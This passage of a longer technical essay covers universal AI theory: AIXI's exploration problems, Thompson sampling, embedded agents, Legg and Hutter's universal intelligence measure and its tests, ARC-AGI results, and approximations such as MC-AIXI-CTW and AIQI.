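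Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), observed similar behaviour in small computer mazes. Their simplified version of AIXI considered a limited set of mazes instead of all programs, and planned six steps ahead. In a 10-by-10 maze with a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four, the agent had mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, it settled at a poor dispenser without finding the better one. How much it explored depended heavily on the set of mazes it started with. When the mazes in that set also differed in their walls and number of dispensers, the agent had more to learn and explored more.

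### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a simple change to how the agent chooses actions, restores asymptotic optimality. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent picks one possible world at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to general environments. Its agent follows the best policy for the sampled world for one effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all the remaining discounted reward, then updates the weights and samples again.

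In the first lever example, Thompson sampling has a one in a thousand chance each round of sampling a world with a weight of 1/1000. AIXI with γ = 0.99 would never test that world, but Thompson sampling eventually will, and a single pull of B then shows whether the agent is in it.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap in performance between this agent and the best possible one shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, which can include all computable environments. The proof requires only that the prior give the true environment some positive weight. The agent's beliefs settle on environments that look the same as the true one under its own behaviour. Because the agent keeps trying the best policy for each environment that retains substantial weight, a policy that is good in the sampled environment eventually becomes good in the true one.

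Regret is the total reward an agent forgoes compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Thompson sampling's average regret per step provably goes to zero if the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that has made mistakes can still get back most of the value by switching to the best policy. Some condition like this is necessary because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap loses reward on every later step. With a fixed discount factor such as 0.99, the condition is very demanding because the environment must allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

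Neither theorem bounds how long this takes, and Thompson sampling can do much worse than AIXI in the meantime. Leike and colleagues give an example with many levers. The first lever always gives a reward slightly below 1. Exactly one of the n others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The sensible choice is to keep pulling the first lever. With 1,000 other levers, a shortfall of 0.001 per pull and 1,000 steps, this loses one unit of reward in total. Thompson sampling keeps trying the other levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

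Thompson sampling also usually did worse than the simplified AIXI in the maze experiments. It would pick a tile, walk there and wait to see if it was a dispenser, and if the tile was more than six steps away, its planner could not find a route. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents the same computing time per action and let them plan ten steps ahead, because Thompson sampling plans for only one world at a time. These results partly reflect the weak planner, but they also suggest that an agent with a guarantee about the infinite future may still do poorly over the next thousand steps.

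AIXI explores too little to be asymptotically optimal, but the standard itself has a more serious problem. Once an agent falls into a trap where every action earns nothing, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent also has to investigate every apparent trap in case it contains a large reward. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents two results from joint work with Michael Cohen and others. The first is an agent called Inq, which meets a stricter version of the standard than Thompson sampling does. Inq's gap almost certainly shrinks to zero and stays there, whereas Thompson sampling can forever keep running tests that lose reward, though less and less often. The second is a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated by its own exploration.

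### An agent outside its own world

In AIXI's equation, each program takes actions as input and outputs percepts. The programs describe everything except the agent, which is treated as separate from the world. AIXI can't be included among the programs because it is incomputable, and they cover only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. A world that contains another AIXI is excluded for the same reason.

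This breaks the argument for why AIXI's predictions improve. Solomonoff's error bound requires the mixture to give the true source positive weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. When two AIXI agents meet, each faces an environment to which it gave no weight, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

Enlarging the list is hard because each addition can change how the players act. Suppose two players each keep a list of strategies the other might use, and the second player's list lacks the first player's actual strategy. Adding it changes what the second player expects, and so how the second player acts. This new strategy may now be missing from the first player's list, and adding it there changes the first player's behaviour in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best responses of players who use it.

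Benja Fallenstein, Leike and others found such a list in 2015 and 2016 using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs that can consult the device. AIXI-like agents could then consider worlds containing agents as capable as themselves, but each agent still treated its own choices as coming from outside the world.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Google team that includes Hutter, treats the agent as part of the world it models. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies how both the agent and its surroundings behave. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and updates its beliefs on both. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, in particular about other agents that resemble it.

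The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If both players cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating against an opponent whose choice is independent, but one point less against a copy that will make the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence will therefore cooperate if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not a copy. Classical game theory recommends defecting even against a copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

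Meulemans and colleagues argue that the universal prior by itself favours this kind of reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same program can serve for both similar agents. They prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

It is debatable whether this is a new ability or a new interpretation. The paper shows that an ordinary agent can reach the same cooperation if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its actions. That belief is false, because the opponent is a separate player. The embedded agent's belief is better justified, and nobody has to add the copying environment by hand.

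The paper proves three main things about these agents:

- If the true universe, including the agent, has positive weight, the agent's predictions of both its surroundings and its own behaviour converge to the truth.
- Several such agents together approach an equilibrium in which each acts in the best way according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.
- There is a predictor, the reflective universal inductor, that can reason about universes containing agents which use the same predictor. It provides the grain of truth that the other two results require.

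The equilibrium result is weaker than it sounds, because Meulemans and colleagues also prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies an equilibrium of this kind. As with the dogmatic prior, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes and never learns otherwise. Putting the agent inside the world lets it model itself and equally capable agents, but it still needs some way to explore.

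No one could run the predictor, because it depends on another imaginary device. The paper also considers more practical agents, which plan only a few steps ahead and use predictions of their own behaviour for everything later. As the agent learns to predict its own planned choices, each new plan builds on earlier ones, so it effectively looks further ahead. But the proof that this leads to full planning requires the agent's predicted behaviour to remain reasonably good after unusual actions, and the paper shows that the universal prior violates this condition. The agent can avoid this problem by planning further and further ahead without limit, but that brings back most of the computation that short plans save.

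### Which defects matter to a builder?

The result on Pareto optimality shows that a theorem was empty. This makes no practical difference, because no builder would have used that theorem to choose between designs.

Although an engineer doesn't choose a universal Turing machine and is unlikely to put half the weight on an imaginary hell, the dogmatic prior illustrates a practical problem. Every learning system starts with some bias, and a system that stops trying an action keeps its existing estimate of that action. One remedy is to give the agent evidence it didn't collect itself. Genewein and colleagues suggest dealing with the arbitrary choice of machine by training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This should work if the data include the actions the agent would avoid, but not if they only show people pulling lever A, however many records there are.

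How much exploration to allow depends on whether mistakes are reversible. In a simulator or a game, the builder can restart after every failure, so something like the recoverability condition holds and Thompson sampling is a reasonable choice. For a robot or a power grid, a builder should not want asymptotic optimality, because it leads to eventual incapacitation. Catt describes an alternative, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a human mentor, asks for help less often over time, and learns to outperform the mentor. In mazes with traps, it did better than the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. Mentee relies on one person's judgement about what is safe to try instead of a theorem about all computable worlds, and I expect most builders would prefer that for irreversible actions.

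The embedding problem matters when a system has to deal with others that are trying to predict it, especially if they are copies of the same model. Each system's behaviour then depends on what it expects the others to do, so a method that assumes the others never change will learn from past behaviour that no longer predicts what they will do. The problem hardly matters for a system that works alone, such as a furnace controller.

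## Can universal intelligence be measured in real systems?

In his thesis, Legg introduces the universal intelligence measure by reasoning that if AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, other agents can be scored by the standard AIXI maximises. No program can calculate the score exactly, but researchers have tried to estimate it by testing agents on samples of simple environments. In 2011 one such test ranked a handful of learning programs in a sensible order, while a related test showed no significant difference between people and a basic learning program. Most measures in use today, including the one Legg now proposes, instead compare AI systems with people.

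### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the score of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length, as in the universal prior.

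The limit on total reward keeps the sum finite. Discounting would do this too, but someone would have to choose the rate, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 hardly looks more than 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, so they let the timing of rewards depend on the environment.

The weights give higher scores to agents that assume simple explanations, even if that assumption is sometimes wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. You get each note if you say "yes", except in the thirteenth round, when saying "yes" gets you shot. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

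This toy version, with invented program lengths, has two agents. One plays perfect chess and otherwise acts at random, and the other can't play chess but learns simple patterns.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
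| **Weighted total** | | | **0.078** | **0.138** |

The learner easily outscores the chess specialist, whose perfect play adds only 0.0002 to its score. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a program that keeps a simple table of which actions have led to reward. They are less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

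AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, because its actions maximise the same weighted average that the formula calculates. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations, so this score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

The ranking of other agents depends on the reference machine. If another machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits and the button games take 6 and 8, the specialist now scores 0.260 and the learner 0.017. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reorder agents. They suggest allowing only simple machines, and expect the choice to matter little for very capable agents. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are the extreme case. If the prior makes AIXI do nothing, an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score.

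### Sampling programs

Calculating K for every environment would be hopeless, even approximately. An earlier test, built from letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j, …", used a computable substitute for K. Even with this substitute, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked around this by generating programs at random, with each extra bit of length halving a program's chance of being drawn. Short programs therefore dominate the sample, and an unweighted average of the agent's rewards estimates a close variant of the weighted sum. They called this measure the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

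Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. At each step, the program read the agent's action and ran for at most 1,000 operations. The first number it wrote became the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second became the observation. They ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

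Legg and Veness tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 steps, the random agent scored lowest, and an agent that picks the action with the best average reward so far scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness, Hutter and others had built, scored highest. It did less well against the others in shorter runs, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

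Legg and Veness expected this order and took it as a sign that the test behaved sensibly. The order held when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the reward and the observation. But they had tried only variations of one reference machine, and they called for tests on others. The experiment showed that sampling is feasible and need not give absurd results, but it gave little reason to trust AIQ with systems whose order isn't known beforehand.

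### People against Q-learning

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had the more ambitious aim of designing a single test for any animal, person or machine, however slow or clever. They called it an anytime test because the examiner could stop it at any moment and have a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run. The test adapts its difficulty to the examinee and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. Its environments must be balanced, so that random behaviour earns nothing on average, and must respond quickly enough for a short test to reveal differences.

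In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test and gave it to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. The player moves between cells. The first of the seven exercises has three cells and the last has nine. Two characters, Good and Evil, also move around, each repeating a fixed pattern. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, but the player isn't told which is which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols. The whole test took 350 moves.

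People averaged 0.237 per move and Q-learning 0.259, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, the published statistics are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. People and Q-learning both did worse as the patterns became more complex.

The comparison favoured Q-learning in one respect, because the experimenters had tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar environments and kept the best. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that the two were equally intelligent. They mainly blamed the universal distribution, which makes simple patterns very likely and rich interaction extremely unlikely. They thought a better test would give more weight to social skills and to knowledge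 that builds up from one task to the next.

Legg and Veness argued instead that these environments were small random structures of a kind that suits algorithms better than people, rather than the random programs on a universal machine that the measure requires. That is a fair defence of the formula, but they tested no people, so they could not show that AIQ would do better. Their sample also leaned towards trivial programs. Almost 40% of the valid ones had ten symbols or fewer, although at around 30 symbols many environments already looked incomprehensible to them.

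A defender could instead accept the result, since Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score especially high. The measure would then be consistent but a poor guide for anyone trying to build a machine that can do what people do. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues evidently shared that concern, because they judged their test by whether it put people ahead, even though they had set out to test people and machines without a human standard.

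### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in the choice of weights.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to scoring performance at all. He argues that developers can produce skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A program that stores millions of game situations and looks up the nearest match to each new one could master any video game if it had unlimited data, but it would be useless at anything else. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

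Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

He also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. Human intelligence is specialised, much as the human body is. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but do worse than a very crude rule when asked for the longest route. Chollet thinks a test has to specify which tasks matter, and that human tasks are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully. His own mathematics still uses program lengths on a universal machine. The main change from Legg and Hutter's formula, which weights tasks by their simplicity, is that people decide how much each task is worth.

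Legg and Hutter had answered some of this in advance. They did not care if an agent used an enormous lookup table, provided it succeeded across a huge range of environments. They also thought efficiency did not belong in the definition, because a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The measure still rewards fast learning to some extent, since slow learners miss rewards.

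The formula also limits how much an agent can gain by training on a single task, since even unlimited training at chess can add no more than chess's tiny weight to the score. A practical test loses much of this protection, because developers who have the program that generates the environments can produce as much practice material as they like. Chollet makes this criticism of benchmarks with computer-generated game levels, and it would apply equally to AIQ, whose code is public.

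Legg and Hutter also argue, more generally, that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit, and they don't consider this definition wrong just because nobody can check for every pattern. The argument is reasonable, but statisticians also have practical tests of randomness that catch bad random number generators, and the intelligence measure has produced nothing comparably useful.

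Legg and Veness suggested calibrating the test with a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each kind of problem would come up about as often as it does in life. That would answer the complaint about irrelevant environments. But somebody would have to decide what the real world's problems are and how often they occur, so the measure would then depend on human judgement.

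### What people use instead

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

The third version is much closer to Legg and Hutter's setting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a test in which the player gets unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover how they work and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The designers build each game by hand and use only ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as objects, basic geometry and simple physics. Program length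 reappears in their check for novelty. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the best systems had caught up with people by November.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
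|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The bottom two rows show that success on the grids can carry over very little to the games. The foundation believes that developers had, by accident or design, trained their models on many puzzles like those in the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the foundation had not given it that code. High scores on private games that a model has never seen are better evidence of adaptability, and they go well beyond what Chollet credited deep learning with in 2019.

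ARC-AGI scores still cover only one family of puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for its own type of puzzle. Scores can also depend on the software around the model. In May 2026, entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* ranged from 5.2% to 63.1% on the public games, depending on the tools and memory people had added.

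A broader approach borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten areas based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero in one of the ten areas. These figures are from October 2025 and don't show how the models of late 2026 would score.

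Legg co-wrote "Levels of AGI" (2023), which grades the performance of AI systems by comparison with people. A "competent" system, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The scheme separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, a distinction that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes as depth and breadth.

Shane Legg's more recent term is "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he proposes a two-stage test. The system first has to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its details then spend months looking for an ordinary task it can't do, and it qualifies if they find none.

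### Why Legg's yardstick changed

In 2007 Legg and Hutter considered independence from human standards one of the measure's main virtues. They called human intelligence tests "highly anthropocentric" and warned that a machine might pass them with a collection of special-purpose tricks. Minimal AGI is anthropocentric by definition, but the months of searching are a sensible precaution against such tricks. The search also reveals failures that an average can hide. In the toy example, the learner beats the specialist despite scoring zero at chess. Legg's newer test would fail a system for one such gap if most people could do the task.

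Hernández-Orallo's work changed in a similar way. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) argued against a call to evaluate AI with human intelligence tests. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, which Hernández-Orallo wrote for a later OECD project on AI and skills, drew on classifications of human abilities to list 14 for describing AI systems.

Legg still seems to support the theory. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place universal AI at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence. But they define the earlier points on that scale by comparison with humans. AGI is human-level, and superintelligence is more capable than large organisations of people. The universal intelligence measure provides no usable reference points because nobody can calculate a real system's score on it.

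Using people as the standard also determines which tasks to count. This is as much a choice as picking a reference machine, but others can inspect and debate it, and it fits what most people want to know, which is when machines will be able to do their work. Tests that compare AI with people now track progress in the field, as Hutter had hoped a formal measure would, and his co-author is helping to design them.

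These tests become less useful once systems outperform the people they are compared with. Systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving all of it in eight months. Comparison with skilled adults can't separate two systems that both beat every adult. The universal measure could in principle still rank them, since its scale extends up to AIXI, but a practical test would need environments rich enough to tell very capable systems apart. The 2011 version could not reliably distinguish a person from Q-learning.

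## What happened when people built approximations of AIXI?

The best-known approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned several small games from scratch in 2010 and played them about as well as possible. It could not handle images or tasks that required long memory, and later agents stayed at the same small scale. An earlier version, AIXItl, was too slow to run at any useful size.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl accepts the estimate only if it can prove that the program never overestimates its reward, then takes the action with the highest accepted estimate.

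There are about $2^l$ such programs, and AIXItl runs each for up to t steps before every action, so choosing an action takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. The length limit matters much more than the time limit, because adding a single bit to l increases the number of steps as much as doubling t. With l = 100, the length of about twelve characters of text, there are roughly $10^{30}$ programs, and a machine that finished a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to choose one action. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) accept in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that algorithms of this kind are not practical in general.

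### Trees instead of programs

MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues developed between 2009 and 2011, replaces both halves of AIXI. It uses context tree weighting, a prediction method from data compression, instead of the mixture of all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search, which had already done well in computer Go, instead of exhaustive planning.

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new observation and reward one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits. For example, a tree might have one probability if the last bit was 1, another if the last two were 10, and a third if they were 00. If trees can use at most the last three bits, this one takes five bits to describe and so starts with a weight of 1/32. Larger trees start with less weight, much as longer programs do under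 the universal prior.

The probabilities are calculated from counts. If a context has so far preceded *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

Suppose a tree's predictions can depend on at most the previous bit. There are then two trees, one that uses no context and one that uses the previous bit, each with a starting weight of 1/2. The history is 0101010, and the first bit serves only as context. The tree without context has counts of three ones and three zeros. The other tree has counted only ones after a 0 and only zeros after a 1, and it gave the six bits 20 times as high a probability, so the weights are now 1/21 and 20/21. The last bit was 0, so the second tree gives a 7/8 probability that the next bit is 1. The first tree gives 1/2, and the weighted mixture gives 6/7.

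Going through the trees individually soon becomes impossible. There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits, 677 that look back at most four, and 458,330 that look back at most five. MC-AIXI-CTW usually looked back 96. Context tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them without listing them, using one rule for every context n:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P^{\text{count}}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{0n}\,P_{1n}$$

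$P^{\text{count}}_n$ is the probability of the bits seen after context n if the tree uses no earlier bits. The product is their probability if the tree also uses the bit before n, which splits n into the longer contexts 0n and 1n. The longest contexts use only the counts. Working back from them to the empty context gives the average over all the trees. Each new bit affects only the contexts it follows, so a depth of 96 requires 97 updates per bit.

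The final version uses a separate set of trees for each bit of an observation or reward. Tic-tac-toe needed 21 sets, because the board took 18 bits and the reward took three.

### Sampling instead of exhaustive planning

An agent that doesn't know the rules of tic-tac-toe has to allow for 19,683 boards after each of its nine possible moves. To search nine moves ahead exhaustively, it would have to consider more than $10^{47}$ futures.

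Monte Carlo tree search samples some of these futures instead. The agent imagines taking an action, draws the next observation and reward from its own predictions, and continues to a fixed horizon. It updates its predictions along the way as if the events were real, then undoes the updates. At each point it has visited before, it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V_a}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

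$\hat V_a$ is the average total reward that followed action a in earlier samples, m is the number of steps left, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. T is the number of visits to this point, and $T_a$ is the number of times the agent chose a there. The second term raises the score of actions the agent has seldom tried, and C controls by how much. At points it has not visited before, the agent simulates random actions up to the horizon. After enough samples, it acts in the real world by taking the action with the best average.

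As the number of samples grows, the result approaches that of an exhaustive search over the same horizon. But the tests used horizons of only two to twelve steps, too short for most exploration to yield a benefit, so Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random some of the time, less often as it gained experience. In Pac-Man, about half its actions were still random after 69,000 steps.

### Results on the small tests

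The agent started each test without being given the rules. Running on an ordinary 2010 workstation, it approached the best possible performance in all eight tests with a known optimum.

| Test | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per action | Time per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor in which all cells look the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Maze in which different cells can look the same | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
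| Tiger: listen, then choose one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger: listen while seated, stand to open a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid in which all cells look the same | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
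| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The poker opponent played a game-theoretically optimal strategy, so the agent could average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. In tic-tac-toe, a win was worth 2 and took at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The agent needed at least 100,000 games to learn tic-tac-toe, partly because it had to discover that playing on an occupied square loses.

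Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner, which averaged random futures after each possible first action and built no search tree. It did about as well as the main planner on most of the tests. It did much worse only on Extended Tiger, averaging −0.97 instead of 3.97, because the agent there has to sit, listen, stand and open a door in the right order. On the other tests, learning to predict the game mattered more than planning.

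MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other general learning methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every test. U-Tree did well in most cases, but it slowed as its history grew, and 50,000 steps could take two days. No public version of U-Tree existed, so the comparison depends partly on how well Veness and colleagues implemented it, though they did tune its settings for each test. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. In the shorter *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of their agent played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million rounds, while the published results for Active-LZ were still below the optimum after 100 million.

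### Pac-Man

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with a 17-by-17 maze, four ghosts and about $10^{60}$ possible states. At each step, the agent received 16 bits instead of a view of the maze. These encoded adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active.

The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and with more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version of Pac-Man, so it is hard to judge how well the agent played.

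### Which parts of AIXI's generality were lost?

The main limitation of the approximation was that it could represent fewer environments than AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW predicts well only if the recent past contains enough information. In Pac-Man, each step took 26 bits for the action, observation and reward, so the agent's 96-bit context covered fewer than four steps, and it could not remember a ghost it had passed ten steps earlier.

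Looking further back adds little computing time, but the agent needs much more experience. Each extra bit can double the number of contexts, and the agent has to learn about each one by counting. When two situations differ in a recent bit, the agent can carry over from one to the other only what it has learned from the bits after that one, even if the situations are otherwise identical. This makes the method a poor fit for pictures, where changing one pixel usually doesn't change what the picture shows. Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or sound.

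The agent kept AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses, its averaging over many of them, and its ability to use one program for quite different games. Proofs also show that it learns well in environments its trees can represent. But people had to choose the encoding, memory, horizon and exploration schedule for each game.

### The Atari comparison

In 2012 Hutter thought a variant of this agent could feasibly learn hundreds of arcade games. A different kind of system, the deep Q-network, had the first broad success with arcade games. DeepMind researchers led by Volodymyr Mnih introduced it in 2013, and in 2015 they published results on 49 Atari games, many of which it played at or above the level of a professional games tester.

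A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes recent screens as input and estimates the future score for each joystick action. The program chooses the action with the highest estimate, without looking ahead. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play, but used the same design and settings for every game.

Its memory was no longer than MC-AIXI-CTW's, because it received only the last four frames. But one frame, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, contains more than 56,000 bits, compared with the 16 that described Pac-Man's surroundings. The network could handle this much input because it learned which features of the screen mattered, so it could apply what it learned from one screen to similar ones.

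The two systems also used additional computing power differently. MC-AIXI-CTW used it to sample more futures per action, which improved planning but did not enable predictions that its trees were unable to represent. With a deep Q-network, builders could use a larger network and train it for longer, which improved the representation. Aslanides and colleagues attribute the success of such systems largely to this ability to scale. They also note that deep Q-networks assume the current input contains nearly all the information the player needs, an assumption AIXI does not make. In Atari games, that assumption was a much smaller handicap than being unable to interpret the screen.

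### Later agents

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues released AIXIjs, an open-source collection of AIXI-like agents. They knew of only one earlier set of substantial experiments on AIXI, the work on MC-AIXI-CTW. They tested their agents in small mazes, but listing every possible maze was impractical, since there are about 70 billion 6-by-6 mazes with only two kinds of tile. In the basic set-up, the agent therefore knew the layout and only had to find the reward dispenser, which left 100 hypotheses in a 10-by-10 maze. The version with unknown walls and several dispensers relied on more hand-built knowledge of how mazes work.

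Planning still took a lot of computation. Sampling 600 futures of six steps each, with 100 hypotheses and five actions, can take up to 1.8 million operations per move. Much of this was wasted on walking back and forth, because the planner did not detect when it had returned to the same place. Aslanides and colleagues meant the software for teaching and research, and they describe the algorithms as models of rational behaviour that were not intended to be efficient.

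Because planning took so much computation, theorists looked for ways to avoid it. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own behaviour as well as its environment. It estimates what would follow each action if it then behaved as usual, and takes the action with the best estimate. Each choice slightly improves on its usual behaviour, and the improvements can accumulate because the agent also learns to predict its improved behaviour.

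Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the model of the environment too. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward over the next H steps for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random. Each prediction can be checked only after those H steps, so AIQI rotates among several predictors. By the time it uses one again, the outcome of that predictor's last prediction is known.

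Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible and stays there. The proof assumes that the predictors give some weight to the true pattern of rewards, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. This is the grain of truth problem again, and the known general solution requires a reflective oracle, which nobody can build. Kim and Lee also add random exploration to Self-AIXI and prove a similar result for it without the original proof's unjustified assumptions.

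The guarantee has no deadline and requires extreme settings. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, where the best possible future is worth 1, the theorem requires more than 1,300 predictors that each distinguish at least 10,000 levels of reward. The agent may explore at most once in 10,000 steps on average.

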